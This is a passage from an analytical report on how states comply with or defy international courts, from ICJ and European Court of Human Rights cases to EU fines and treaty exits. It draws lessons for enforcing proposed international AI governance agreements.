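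A stricter test is whether the state did something it would not otherwise have done. By that standard, the trade cases and the *Arctic Sunrise* settlement support the reply. The Nicaragua case mostly supports Allison, because the war and the embargo ended after an election won by the side Washington favored. The South China Sea case supports him more clearly, at least so far. *Avena* fits neither account, because the president tried to comply and American law stopped him.

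Allison therefore seems broadly right about disputes that a government considers vital to its security, but "impunity" is too strong a word for other disputes. When great powers did change their behavior, they usually avoided admitting that a court had made them do it. Confidential terms, an amnesty and an aid package let them change course without appearing to lose.

### A small sample of famous cases

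These few rulings span four decades, and people remember them largely because a powerful state resisted. The 1984 judgment that divided the Gulf of Maine between the United States and Canada gets much less attention. Both countries accepted it, in the same year that Nicaragua sued the United States.

Studies that cover more cases give a less bleak picture. Constanze Schulte's 2004 study, which Garay and colleagues summarise, found only four ICJ cases, including Nicaragua, in which states had openly disregarded a final judgment, and some of those states later complied at least in part. Another study in their review found full compliance with 80% of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60% of those from 1987 to 2004. These figures cover states of every size, so they are weak evidence of how the most powerful ones respond.

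The record is also biased in the other direction. The ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, so a government that expects to lose something important can often block the case. The rulings that great powers would be most likely to defy are therefore missing from the record. It isn't possible to tell which bias is larger.

States have a worse record of complying with provisional measures. These measures resemble an order to halt a training run more closely than final judgments do, because they are urgent and tell a government to stop. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) reports that states did not comply with the substance of provisional measures in about half of cases since 2001. But when the court also ordered a state to report on what it had done, the state always filed the report.

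Under an AI agreement, the United States and China might likewise submit the required paperwork but continue any project they thought vital to their security. Under the MIRI draft, either country could probably veto an adverse ruling instead of defying it.

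## What supervising bodies can do when a state refuses

When a state ignores a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, the Committee of Ministers can send a reminder, supervise the case more closely, adopt an interim resolution or start infringement proceedings. As a last resort, it can suspend or expel the state. The milder steps are effective at getting governments to answer. Infringement proceedings have helped free one political prisoner and failed to free another. No state has lost its membership for ignoring a judgment.

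### Letters and closer supervision

The Council of Europe sent 69 reminder letters about late action plans in 2025, down from 82 the year before. States filed 883 action plans and reports in 2025, compared with 610 in 2019. The letters probably help most with governments that are disorganised or have forgotten. They do little when a government has stopped replying, as Azerbaijan did in March 2025. By the end of that year, the Committee had been waiting more than six months for Azerbaijan to confirm payment in 112 cases.

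The Committee can next move the case to enhanced supervision and discuss it at a quarterly meeting, where the government has to explain itself to other governments. It examined 151 cases or groups of cases in 2025, and ten ministers or other senior officials came to speak, twice as many as in 2024. Six leading cases or groups made enough progress to return to standard supervision.

*Kavala v. Türkiye* shows the limits of closer supervision. In 2025 the Committee discussed Osman Kavala's imprisonment at every meeting, including the ordinary ones that normally deal with other business. Türkiye sent a deputy justice minister, but Kavala stayed in prison.

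### Interim resolutions

An interim resolution is a formal public statement that a supervising body adopts while a case is still open. It usually criticises the state and demands particular steps, but it carries no penalty.

In September 2025 the Committee adopted a resolution about Turkish prisoners whose life sentences no court or board can review. It pointed out several ways Türkiye could change the rules and asked for information by June 2026. Turkey Litigation Support Project's *Türkiye Implementation Watch* reported no progress a year after the resolution. The organisation campaigns for this reform, so it is not neutral, but it would have had good reason to publicise a concession.

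Azerbaijan received at least five interim resolutions calling for the release of Ilgar Mammadov, the opposition politician, before the Committee tried something stronger.

### How infringement proceedings work

Infringement proceedings have existed since 2010. The Committee gives the state formal notice, then votes on whether to refer the case to the Grand Chamber. The judges decide whether the state has carried out the judgment, without reconsidering the original violation. If they find that it has not, the case returns to the Committee, which still cannot fine the state.

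The vote requires two thirds of all representatives entitled to sit on the Committee, currently 31 of 46. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and a vote in June 2026 shows how hard this makes it to reach 31. Turkish Minute's *Council of Europe rejects Turkey’s bid to close Cyprus property rights case* reports that the Committee decided by 25 votes to two, with 19 abstentions, to keep supervising a judgment about the homes of displaced Greek Cypriots. That was enough to keep the case open and start drafting a question for the court about what the judgment means. Sending the question will take 31 votes, so Cyprus would need the support of at least six more governments.

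The Committee has used infringement proceedings twice. The dates below come mainly from the Council of Europe's *Case of Ilgar Mammadov against Azerbaijan and 2 other cases* (2020), a case summary by the legal database Lexploria, and Bianet's *A comprehensive legal summary of the ECtHR Grand Chamber’s judgment* (2026).

| Stage | Mammadov v. Azerbaijan | Kavala v. Türkiye |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 2013 | 18 October 2017 |
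| First judgment in Strasbourg | 22 May 2014 | 10 December 2019 |
| Judgment becomes final | 13 October 2014 | 11 May 2020 |
| Committee refers the case back to the court | 5 December 2017 | 2 February 2022 |
| Court finds that the state has failed to comply | 29 May 2019 | 11 July 2022 |
| Release | 13 August 2018, with conditions | Refused again on 13 November 2026 |
| Conviction | Quashed on 23 April 2020 | Life sentence still in force |
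| Committee closes the case | 3 September 2020 | Open |

### Mammadov: one man released and cleared

Police arrested Mammadov shortly after he blogged about a street protest, and a court sentenced him to seven years. The Strasbourg judges found that the real purpose of the arrest was to silence or punish him for criticising the government. Azerbaijan kept him in prison for nearly four years after that judgment became final. It released him eight months after the Committee started infringement proceedings, before the Grand Chamber had ruled.

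The timing suggests the proceedings mattered. Collis (2021), in *The impact of infringement proceedings in the Mammadov/Mammadli group of cases*, calls them a significant factor in the release and the later acquittal. But Mammadov had already served more than five of his seven years, so the government gave up less by releasing him than it would have in 2014.

Later events provide better evidence. The Committee was supervising Mammadov's case alongside those of other critics Azerbaijan had prosecuted for similar reasons, but the infringement judgment concerned only him. In March 2020 the Committee adopted an interim resolution deploring the convictions of the whole group and asked for a report by 30 April. One week before the deadline, Azerbaijan's Supreme Court acquitted Mammadov and Rasul Jafarov, a member of his political movement. In March 2021 the Committee adopted another strongly worded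 resolution about the remaining applicants, with a deadline of 30 April 2021, but no reply had been published by then.

The government, the Committee and the kind of demand were the same in both years, so the formal finding of a breach probably made the difference for Mammadov. Azerbaijan insisted that the judgment "concerned one particular case". Collis, whose legal centre represented Jafarov and other applicants, argues that the Committee should refer every case in a group and also ask the judges to rule on general measures.

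The Council of Europe called the procedure "unprecedented and successful" when it closed the case in 2020. In the same announcement, it expressed serious concern that six other people's convictions still stood. They had left prison, but Collis reports that they could not run for election or travel freely. Azerbaijan had also done little to stop prosecutors from using criminal law against other critics.

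### Kavala: three judgments and no release

Kavala is a businessman who helped found many Turkish civil society groups. Prosecutors accused him of trying to overthrow the government through the Gezi Park protests of 2013, and later of involvement in the attempted coup of 2016. The Strasbourg court found in 2019 that the authorities had no reasonable grounds for the first accusation and wanted to silence him.

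The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Türkiye* (2026) describes how the Turkish courts responded in Osman Kavala's case. In February 2020 a court acquitted him of charges over the Gezi Park protests, and the authorities immediately rearrested him on new charges. In December 2020 the Constitutional Court rejected his complaint by eight votes to seven. In April 2022, less than three months after the Committee of Ministers had started infringement proceedings, an Istanbul court sentenced him to life imprisonment without any prospect of review.

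The Committee and the Grand Chamber both moved faster than they had with Azerbaijan, but this did not help. The Committee referred Kavala's case less than 21 months after the final judgment, compared with more than three years for Mammadov's, and the Grand Chamber took five months instead of almost 18.

The case has moved quickly in 2026, though not towards release:

- *March and June:* the Committee repeated its call for Kavala's immediate release.
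- *25 August:* the Grand Chamber ruled on his second application. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) announced that it had found, by 15 votes to 2, several violations in his trial and detention. It ordered Türkiye to release him "at the earliest possible date" and treated his conviction as null and void.
- *16 September:* the Committee gave Türkiye until 14 October to explain how it would release him, according to Council of Europe's *Kavala v. Türkiye* (2026). It undertook to consider further action by its December meeting.
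- *13 October:* an Istanbul court refused to reopen the trial or release him.
- *13 November:* a second Istanbul court dismissed his lawyers' appeal. Bianet's *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına uymayı bir kez daha reddetti* (2026) reports its reasoning, which was that Kavala still had a complaint pending before the Constitutional Court. The Grand Chamber had already rejected that argument in August.

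The Committee has also asked Türkiye for a new action plan by March 2027, so part of the case is back at the first stage of supervision seven years after the first judgment.

Two differences may explain why Azerbaijan gave way and Türkiye did not. Mammadov was near the end of a fixed sentence, while Kavala is serving life for an alleged attempt to overthrow the state, so releasing Kavala would be a much larger admission. Türkiye is also a NATO ally of many of the governments on the Committee, which may make them reluctant to threaten it. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

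The Committee is also still asking for the release of Selahattin Demirtaş, a former leader of a pro-Kurdish party who has been in prison since 2016. He may be released under a new law that could suspend some sentences, which Türkiye passed as part of its effort to end its conflict with the Kurdistan Workers' Party. In Council of Europe's *Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey* (2026), the Committee welcomes the law and asks whether it covers him. If he is freed that way, Türkiye will have complied without admitting that a court made it do so, much as Russia did when it used an amnesty to free the *Arctic Sunrise* crew.

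### Suspension and expulsion

In July 2022, newspapers described the infringement ruling against Türkiye as a step towards suspension from the Council of Europe. More than four years later, the Committee has not suspended Türkiye. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other groups complained that the Council had yet to take meaningful action over Kavala. The Council did expel Russia in 2022, but for invading Ukraine.

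Collis called suspending a state's voting rights the "nuclear option" and thought it politically unfeasible against Azerbaijan. Suspension might also make a government less willing to cooperate, and expelling the state would eventually remove the court's protection from the people whose rights it had violated.

That leaves a wide gap between a critical resolution and losing membership. The European Implementation Network wants the Council of Europe to use two measures in between. One is a joint procedure in which the Committee, the Parliamentary Assembly and the Secretary General respond to flagrant resistance. The other is a formal inquiry under Article 52 of the Convention, which would oblige a government to explain how its law gives effect to the Convention. Both would make refusal more politically damaging, though neither carries a financial penalty.

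### Reporting a state to the Organization of American States

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has far fewer options. Under Article 65 of the American Convention, the Court must identify the states that have not complied with its judgments in its annual report to the OAS General Assembly, and it can add recommendations. The Convention does not specify what the Assembly should do next.

In practice, the OAS General Assembly has generally thanked the Inter-American Court for its report and urged all states to comply. In 2008, for example, the court ordered Venezuela to reinstate three judges it had unlawfully dismissed. Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the judgment unenforceable that December. In 2012 the Inter-American Court decided to report the case under Article 65, but the OAS took no step that changed Venezuela's position.

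In the early 2000s the Inter-American Court's president, Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, urged the OAS to create a permanent group of states to follow up on judgments, but the OAS did not create one. Many of the governments that would sit in such a group have not complied with judgments against them, so they have little reason to press others. The OAS can act firmly when its members agree, as it did when it suspended Honduras within days of the 2009 coup. But its rules allow suspension when a democratic government is overthrown, not when a state ignores a court judgment.

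### What money adds

Unlike either human rights system, the European Union can take or withhold money from a government that defies it. Its Court of Justice can fine a member state for each day it disobeys a ruling. If the state won't pay, the European Commission, the EU's executive, subtracts the fine from money the EU owes that state. The EU can also withhold development and recovery funds until a government meets conditions on the rule of law.

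Poland and Hungary have tested both methods.

| Dispute | Amount | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's Turów coal mine, fined from September 2021 | €500,000 a day, about €68 million in total | Poland settled with Czechia, which had brought the case, in February 2022 | The mine never stopped, as the court had ordered |
| Poland's disciplinary chamber for judges, fined from October 2021 | €1 million a day, halved in April 2023; more than €550 million in total | Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 | Other parts of the system that the court had told Poland to suspend stayed in place |
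| Hungary's asylum rules, fined from June 2024 | €200 million, plus €1 million a day | The Commission collected the money by deduction | Hungary kept the main restrictions through 2025 |
| Poland's recovery funds, withheld from 2022 | About €35 billion at first | Parliament passed a bill on judicial discipline in early 2023 | The president sent it to the Constitutional Court, and it never took effect |
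| Hungary's EU funds, withheld from December 2022 | €6.3 billion suspended by EU governments, and much more held back under other rules | Hungary strengthened its judges' council in 2023, and the Commission released about €10 billion | Hungary let about €1 billion expire at the end of 2024 without meeting the remaining conditions |

Although the fines were large for a court, they were small for a state. A million euros a day comes to €365 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of Hungary's annual output. A government that gains votes from a strict asylum policy might be willing to pay that. Poland made a partial change within nine months of its largest fine, but it also stood to lose recovery money worth about a hundred times a year of fines, which may well have mattered more.

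Withholding funds also gave the opposition something to offer voters, which a fine rarely does. Donald Tusk campaigned in 2023 on a promise to get the money released. Two months after he took office, the Commission allowed Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because of his government's reform plans. The withheld money may have helped the opposition win power, but a hostile president still blocked the reforms.

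It also gave Hungary something to bargain over. The Commission released the €10 billion in December 2023, one day before a summit at which Hungary could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions. Many members of the European Parliament suspected a trade, and the Parliament took the Commission to court over the decision. Officials who can lift a penalty are vulnerable to this pressure whenever the offender can veto something else they want.

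The overall figures do not show that the Luxembourg court's power to fine makes states obey. The European Implementation Network and its partner assessed 382 rulings on the rule of law that the court issued between 2019 and 2025. States had fully complied with 58% and partly with about 25%. Hungary had fully complied with 25%, and had carried out 26% of the Strasbourg court's leading judgments from the previous decade. The two courts decide different questions, and most of the Luxembourg rulings carried no fine, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fines. Still, if the possibility of a fine were a strong deterrent, Hungary's two records should differ more.

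How quickly the Court of Justice fined a state depended on the procedure. It fined Poland less than four months after ordering the country to suspend the work of its disciplinary chamber, because that was an emergency order made before the final judgment. It fined Hungary under the ordinary procedure, which requires a second judgment, and that took three and a half years from the first.

### Complaint, council decision and sanctions in the AI drafts

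A complaint under the MIRI draft would begin with the steps that work best in Strasbourg. Most accused governments would probably reply, just as most governments file action plans in Strasbourg. Because a reply might be false, the draft adds inspections, which the Committee of Ministers cannot order. Inspections would matter a great deal if a state were hiding a data centre, but establishing the facts may not make a state comply. Türkiye has never disputed that Kavala is in prison, yet it has not released him.

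If inspectors found a forbidden training run, the Executive Council could declare a violation, though a Council member could probably veto a declaration against itself. Such a declaration would most resemble an infringement judgment, which in Azerbaijan's case seems to have achieved something that years of criticism had not. But Azerbaijan then did only what the judgment covered. A government might likewise respond to a Council decision about one building by shutting that building and continuing elsewhere, so the decision would have to cover the whole programme.

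A call for sanctions would then depend on governments that may prefer to stay out of the dispute. In the Cyprus case, 19 of 46 states abstained on whether to keep a file open, even though the decision had almost no consequences for them. More would presumably hesitate to cut trade with a large partner. The other AI texts are weaker still. Recommendations under the Council of Europe's AI convention would have about as much force as an interim resolution.

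Even leaving aside the MIRI draft's protective actions, some of the proposed penalties add pressure that human rights courts lack. Trager and colleagues propose certificates that a state would need in order to trade freely in AI products. These resemble the withholding of EU funds, because a government has to meet the conditions before it gets the benefit. The certificates would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips and sell AI products abroad. The United States and China are less exposed, since each has a large domestic market and other countries depend on trading with them.

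Like the Commission's deductions, remote off-switches in chips don't need the offender's cooperation. But switching off the chips would stop the training run, whereas taking €1 million a day from Hungary left its asylum rules in place. This would work only on chips that contained the switch, and only if the state had not found a way to disable it.

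## What happens when a state leaves or threatens to leave

A state that leaves a human rights court still owes whatever it owed when its exit took effect. Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state leave on six months' notice once it has been a party for five years, but keeps it responsible for anything it did before its exit takes effect. The American Convention has a similar rule with a year's notice. Both rules cover cases the court has not yet decided. If police had tapped the journalist's telephone in August and the state had left in September, the journalist could still sue and the government would still have to pay.

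Obligations that remain after a state leaves are more awkward when they involve reforms. The Council of Europe holds that a former member must fully carry out the judgments against it, including any changes to the law. But a state that has left could presumably change the law and repeal the change a week later without breaching the treaty, which no longer binds it.

Governments have rarely honoured these duties while the leaders who took the country out remained in power. The clearest cases of compliance came after domestic politics changed.

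### Russia before 2022

Russia ratified the Convention in 1998. Vadim Prokhorov, a Russian lawyer interviewed in Meduza's *Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints* (2026), says that in the early 2000s Russia took steps in response to the court's main rulings because Vladimir Putin's government wanted to look like a European one. By Putin's later years in power, Prokhorov says, Russia's only response was to pay compensation.

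*How to ensure the implementation of judgments*, Tony Vaughan's September 2026 report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, gives a similar account. Russia generally paid ordinary applicants, but it refused to pay in cases about Georgia and the breakaway Moldovan region of Transnistria, and it almost never made the wider reforms that would have prevented new violations. The closure figures are consistent with this account. From 2016 to 2021 the Committee of Ministers closed 1,287 Russian cases, of which only 63 were leading cases.

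Russia also gave itself a legal way to refuse to carry out Strasbourg judgments. In July 2015 its Constitutional Court held that the constitution took precedence over international treaties. A law passed that December let the court declare a Strasbourg judgment impossible to carry out, as I-CONnect's *Russia’s Constitutional Court Declares Judgment of the European Court “Impossible” to Enforce* describes. The court first used this power in April 2016, against a judgment on prisoners' right to vote. In January 2017 it ruled that Russia did not have to pay about €1.8 billion to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, as The Moscow Times (2017) reported.

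In the first five years, the justice ministry asked the Constitutional Court to block only those two judgments, according to Riddle, a website on Russian politics. The prisoner case ended in a compromise like Britain's. Russia created a milder form of detention whose inmates could vote, and the Committee closed the case in 2019. Russia didn't need such a law for most of its non-compliance, since the government could just leave a reform undone.

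### What happened to the cases after expulsion

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 15 March, with expulsion imminent, it announced that it was leaving the Council of Europe, and the Committee of Ministers expelled it the next day. The Convention stopped applying to Russia on 16 September. The table uses the Council of Europe's annual figures.

| Year | New Russian cases | Closed | Pending at year's end |
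|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 281 | 385 | 1,585 |
| 2019 | 240 | 162 | 1,663 |
| 2020 | 218 | 92 | 1,789 |
| 2021 | 267 | 133 | 1,942 |
| 2022 | 413 | 3 | 2,352 |
| 2023 | 214 | 0 | 2,566 |
| 2024 | 301 | 0 | 2,867 |
| 2025 | 158 | 0 | 3,025 |

Closures were already falling before the invasion. The 2018 peak also flatters Russia, because 367 of that year's 385 closures were repetitive cases.

New Russian cases arrived at nearly the same rate before and after the break, about 277 a year from 2016 to 2021 and 272 a year from 2022 to 2025. The backlog grew faster because the Committee stopped closing cases. If it had kept closing about 215 a year, its 2016–2021 average, some 2,170 cases would have been pending at the end of 2025 instead of 3,025. The break therefore accounts for roughly 850 of the pending cases, most of which would have been repetitive.

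A Russian law that took effect on 11 June 2022 ruled out enforcing any judgment that became final after 15 March. Applicants with older judgments had until 1 January 2023 to collect their money, and they could receive it only in roubles, through a bank account in Russia. The bank account requirement must have been a serious obstacle for people who had fled the country.

Older judgments could also go unpaid. In 2021 the Strasbourg court awarded €52,000 to Zubair Idrisov, who had been tortured and wrongly imprisoned. Caucasian Knot, a regional news site, reports that a Moscow court refused to order payment. It sided with prosecutors who argued that paying would contradict the constitutional order and that compliance with Strasbourg was voluntary.

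The Committee of Ministers still lets Russia attend meetings about its own cases, without a vote, but Russia does not come. Between March 2022 and December 2025 the Committee adopted 63 decisions on Russian cases. It also has the Secretary General write to the Russian foreign minister. In the letter of December 2025, the Secretary General regretted that there was no sign that Russia had carried out any part of any judgment since 2022 (Council of Europe, 2025).

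### Separating the war from the exit

Russia's invasion, its expulsion and the end of the Convention's application all fell within seven months, so annual figures can't separate their effects. The order of events helps a little, because Russia stopped communicating with the Committee in March 2022, six months before the Convention ceased to apply. The end of the Convention's application therefore can't explain why Russia stopped cooperating.

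War alone doesn't explain it either, since Ukraine had 97 cases closed in 2025, including 11 leading ones, while fighting for its survival. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine wants to belong to European institutions and depends on their support.

The remaining explanation is the political break with Europe. Russia was already leaving when it was expelled, so the expulsion confirmed the break but did not cause it. Russia had paid most ordinary awards to stay on good terms with Europe, and it no longer had that reason to pay. If this explanation is right, keeping Russia in the organisation might have preserved its representation there and some official contacts, but probably not much compliance.

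### Who is owed the money

Russia's debt stood at €3.39 billion in July 2026, including interest, but most of it did not result from Russia's exit. According to Vaughan's breakdown, €2.71 billion, or 80%, is the Yukos award, which Russia had refused to pay five years before it was expelled. Three cases brought by Georgia make up another €424 million, and all the other individual cases together come to about €257 million.

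EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026) puts the number of unpaid victims at more than 50,000. About 30,000 are Georgians and 2,000 are Moldovans, whom Russia would probably not have paid anyway. But about 18,000 are applicants in Russian cases, including many of the kind Russia used to pay. They probably lost the most from the exit, though their awards are a small part of the total.

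On 30 September 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly backed two ways of collecting the money without Russia's consent. One is a fund that would receive Russian state assets held abroad and pay applicants from them. The other would let applicants enforce their awards in the courts of countries where Russia has property. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Council of Europe had never before endorsed concrete proposals for enforcing awards against a state unwilling to pay.

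Western governments have immobilised about €260 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The main obstacle to using these assets to pay awards against Russia is state immunity, the rule that protects one state's property from another state's courts. Some lawyers argue that Russia waived this protection when it accepted the Strasbourg court's authority. For the future awards to Ukraine, the Assembly argues that using the assets would be a lawful countermeasure, meaning a temporary and reversible step to make Russia meet its obligations. Neither argument has been settled, and the Assembly can only recommend action, which governments would have to take.

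Even if the plan works, governments could seldom use it in other cases. They froze the assets because Russia had invaded a neighbour, not because it had ignored a court. A state that merely left would probably keep control of its reserves.

### The court stops hearing most Russian cases

After Russia's exit, the European Court of Human Rights kept ruling against it in large numbers of cases. The court's country profile, *Russia* (2026), records 7,474 applications decided in 2024 and 2,839 in 2025. On 3 September 2026, the court announced that it would not examine another 879 applications, the oldest from 2007. Three were from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024.

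Amnesty International notes that the court acknowledged these complaints contained potentially well-founded allegations, but thought they raised no issue important enough for Russia's responsibility or for the development of the law. The court called the situation exceptional in its *Update on processing of applications against the Russian Federation* (2026). About 5,700 cases remain, all connected with the conflicts in Ukraine and Georgia.

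Lawyers whose clients lost their cases disagree about how much this matters. One who still works in Russia told Meduza that the rulings made no practical difference, even to asylum claims, where they only added weight. Maxim Olenichev, who had six complaints on the list, thinks a short judgment on each would have required few resources, documented the violation and created a debt that gathers interest. The Russian human rights group Memorial argues that saving resources can't justify refusing to hear a case, and that a future democratic government would need the record.

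Memorial has the better argument about the value of a record, given what happened in Greece and Peru. But the court's choice was predictable, because its budget is limited, Russia no longer contributes to it, and citizens of 46 member states are waiting for rulings. Russia remained legally responsible in these cases after it left, but the court was willing to rule on them for only four years.

### Other exits from human rights courts

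Few states have left a human rights court altogether. Only Greece and Russia have left the European system. In the Americas, two of the 22 states that had accepted the court's jurisdiction (Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela) completed a withdrawal. In Africa, five of the twelve states that allowed individuals to sue them have withdrawn that permission.

| State | What came before the exit | Notice period | Conduct afterwards | Return |
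|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1969 | Findings of torture and a looming vote on suspension | Six months for the Convention | Ignored the findings while the dictatorship lasted | 1974 |
| Trinidad and Tobago, 1998 | Petitions that delayed executions | One year | Hanged ten men in 1999; kept the mandatory death penalty | None |
| Peru, 1999 | An order to retry four people convicted by a military court | None; it claimed immediate effect | Rejected the court's authority for 18 months | Cancelled the exit in 2001 |
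| Venezuela, 2012 | A series of defeats that the government called biased | One year | Left judgments on earlier events largely unimplemented | Disputed, 2019 |
| Rwanda, 2016 | A case brought by a jailed opposition leader | One year, set by the court | Stopped taking part in cases | None |
| Tanzania, 2019 | A large number of cases, many from prisoners | One year | Kept the mandatory death penalty | None |
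| Benin, 2020 | Orders in a bank dispute and in an opponent's case | One year | Kept constitutional changes the court told it to repeal | None |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2020 | An order to suspend the arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, a presidential hopeful | One year | Kept Soro out of that year's election | None |
| Russia, 2022 | The invasion of Ukraine | None for membership; six months for the Convention | Stopped all cooperation | None |
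| Tunisia, 2025 | A 2022 order to restore constitutional democracy | One year | Closed direct access for new individual cases in March 2026 | None |

Greece is the most encouraging example. Army officers seized power there in 1967, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the country. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, found that the regime had tortured prisoners. On 12 December 1969, as the Committee of Ministers prepared to vote on suspending Greece from the Council of Europe, the Greek foreign minister announced that the country was leaving.

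The Greek dictatorship ignored the findings from Strasbourg and survived for more than four years. The findings didn't bring it down; it collapsed in July 1974 after a disastrous intervention in Cyprus. The new democratic government wanted Greece's membership in the Council of Europe back and rejoined within months. In 1975, Greek courts convicted military policemen of torture.

Peru's attempt to leave the Inter-American Court of Human Rights failed partly because the court refused to accept it. In 1999 President Alberto Fujimori's government tried to withdraw from the court's jurisdiction while remaining a party to the American Convention. The judges ruled that the Convention did not allow this. Peru would have to leave the whole treaty, with a year's notice, and the court would keep hearing cases against it until then.

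Fujimori fled the country in November 2000. In January 2001 Peru cancelled the withdrawal, and it soon accepted responsibility for a massacre by an army death squad. The court ruled that the amnesty protecting the killers had no legal effect, which helped reopen prosecutions, and in 2009 Peruvian judges sentenced Fujimori to 25 years in prison. This kind of compliance can also be reversed, as when Peru released him in December 2023 against the court's orders.

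Trinidad and Tobago waited out its notice period for leaving the Inter-American human rights system, then carried out the executions it wanted. Its final court of appeal, the Privy Council in London, had ruled in 1993 that holding someone on death row for more than five years was likely to be inhuman treatment, and complaints to the Inter-American system could use up much of that time. Trinidad gave notice in May 1998, its withdrawal took effect a year later, and within days it began hanging prisoners. It executed ten men that summer, including two whom the Inter-American Court had ordered it to spare while their cases were pending. In 2002 the Inter-American Court ruled against Trinidad in cases that predated its exit, but the death penalty for murder is still mandatory there. Trinidad has executed nobody since 1999, but it is hard to credit the Inter-American Court with that because many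 other legal obstacles remain.

Venezuela's return to the American Convention is mostly formal. In 2019 the opposition-led National Assembly, which claimed to be the legitimate authority, ratified the convention again and backdated the ratification to the day the withdrawal had taken effect. Nicolás Maduro's government, which controlled the courts and police, did not recognise this. The Dominican Republic's status is also doubtful. In 2014 its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the country had never validly accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, but the country has not formally left, and the court still treats it as bound.

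The African exits are more numerous, probably because governments lose so little by them. A government that withdraws only this permission keeps its seat in the African Union and most of its reputation for supporting human rights. The Inter-American judges did not let Peru make this kind of partial exit, while the African judges allowed it. Both courts were interpreting a text, not simply choosing a policy, but the difference suggests that states will use an exit much more often when they lose little by it.

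These governments remained partly subject to the African Court after withdrawing. In 2017, the court ruled that Rwanda had violated the free speech of Victoire Ingabire, a jailed opposition leader who had brought her case before the withdrawal. President Paul Kagame released her under a pardon the following year. Rwanda did not present the pardon as compliance with the ruling, and it may not have been.

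### The Philippines and the International Criminal Court

Rodrigo Duterte's arrest in March 2025 is the most striking example of a state's obligations having consequences after it leaves a treaty. He was arrested on a warrant from the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity, so it is not a human rights court. Its founding treaty has a similar exit rule, under which a state must give a year's notice and keeps its duties concerning earlier events.

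As president of the Philippines, Duterte led a campaign against drugs in which police and gunmen killed thousands of people. After the ICC prosecutor began a preliminary examination in February 2018, Duterte announced that the country would leave the court. The withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. In 2021 the ICC's judges authorised an investigation limited to killings before that date, and the Philippine Supreme Court said the government still had to cooperate over events from when the country was a member.

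Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who became president in 2022 with Duterte's daughter Sara as his vice-president, at first said he would not help the ICC. The two families then fell out, and in February 2025 the House of Representatives impeached Sara Duterte. The following month, police arrested her father at Manila airport on an ICC warrant and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. The government, which had not rejoined the court, said it was assisting Interpol.

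The legal duty stayed the same between 2022 and 2025, but the president's interest in honouring it changed. The duty still mattered, because without an open case and a warrant, Marcos would have had no international court to send his rival to.

Handing over one man is also much easier than most of what human rights courts order. Marcos needed a few police officers and an aircraft but no vote in parliament. Even so, the arrest came six years after the Philippines' exit took effect. Burundi left the ICC in 2017 and has had no comparable political change. The judges authorised an investigation two days before Burundi's exit, but no suspect has publicly appeared before the court.

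### Threatening to leave

A state can get some of the benefits of leaving without leaving. Russia did so in the dispute that followed its annexation of Crimea in 2014. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly suspended the voting rights of Russian members, who then stayed away. In 2017 Russia, one of the Council's largest funders, stopped paying its contributions, and its officials hinted that it might leave. In June 2019 the Assembly let the Russian delegation back with full rights, although Russia still held Crimea.

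Supporters of the deal argued that expelling Russia would deny more than 140 million people access to the court. This was a serious argument, because the deal let Russians bring complaints about events in three more years, and many won judgments, though Russia left later ones unpaid. But Russia also learned that the organisation would drop a penalty to keep it as a member. We cannot know whether this affected the decision to invade Ukraine, but it probably mattered little compared with military considerations.

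In Britain, the threat to leave comes from politicians who hope to govern. In June 2022 an order from the Strasbourg court helped stop the first flight taking asylum seekers to Rwanda. Leaving the Convention then became a mainstream proposal on the right. Reform UK promised to leave, and in October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, committed her party to leaving if it won the next election.

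The Convention requires only six months' notice to leave, but other agreements would complicate a British exit. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, requires the Convention to be part of the law there. Britain's 2020 trade agreement with the EU lets either side end cooperation on policing and extradition if the other abandons the Convention. Britain could still leave, but its government would have to reopen questions about peace in Northern Ireland and police cooperation with the EU to change its asylum policy.

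Other governments want to keep the court but change what it decides. In May 2025 the leaders of nine EU countries, including Italy, Denmark and Poland, published a letter saying that the court had sometimes interpreted the Convention too broadly in cases about expelling foreign criminals. They did not threaten to leave. In response, Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, warned against political pressure on the court.

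By December 2025, 27 of the 46 member states had signed a joint statement asking for more freedom in migration cases. Ministers from all 46 chose to pursue this through a political declaration, planned for a meeting in Chișinău in May 2026, rather than amend the Convention. A declaration doesn't change the treaty's wording or bind the judges, but it lets the governments that elect and pay them, and decide whether to obey them, say how they would like that wording read.

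### Whether judges give way

Some evidence suggests that judges respond to this kind of pressure. In *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020), Stiansen and Erik Voeten found that the European Court of Human Rights became more restrained towards established democracies after several of them began to criticise it. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), Laurence Helfer and Voeten found a growing number of Grand Chamber dissents in which judges accused the majority of quietly cutting back the protection that earlier rulings had given.

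Neither finding proves that the judges were afraid. Established democracies may have improved their own courts, leaving Strasbourg with less to correct. Dissenting judges also tend to describe the majority unfavorably. And because governments nominate the candidates for judge, the court can become more cautious without any judge changing their mind.

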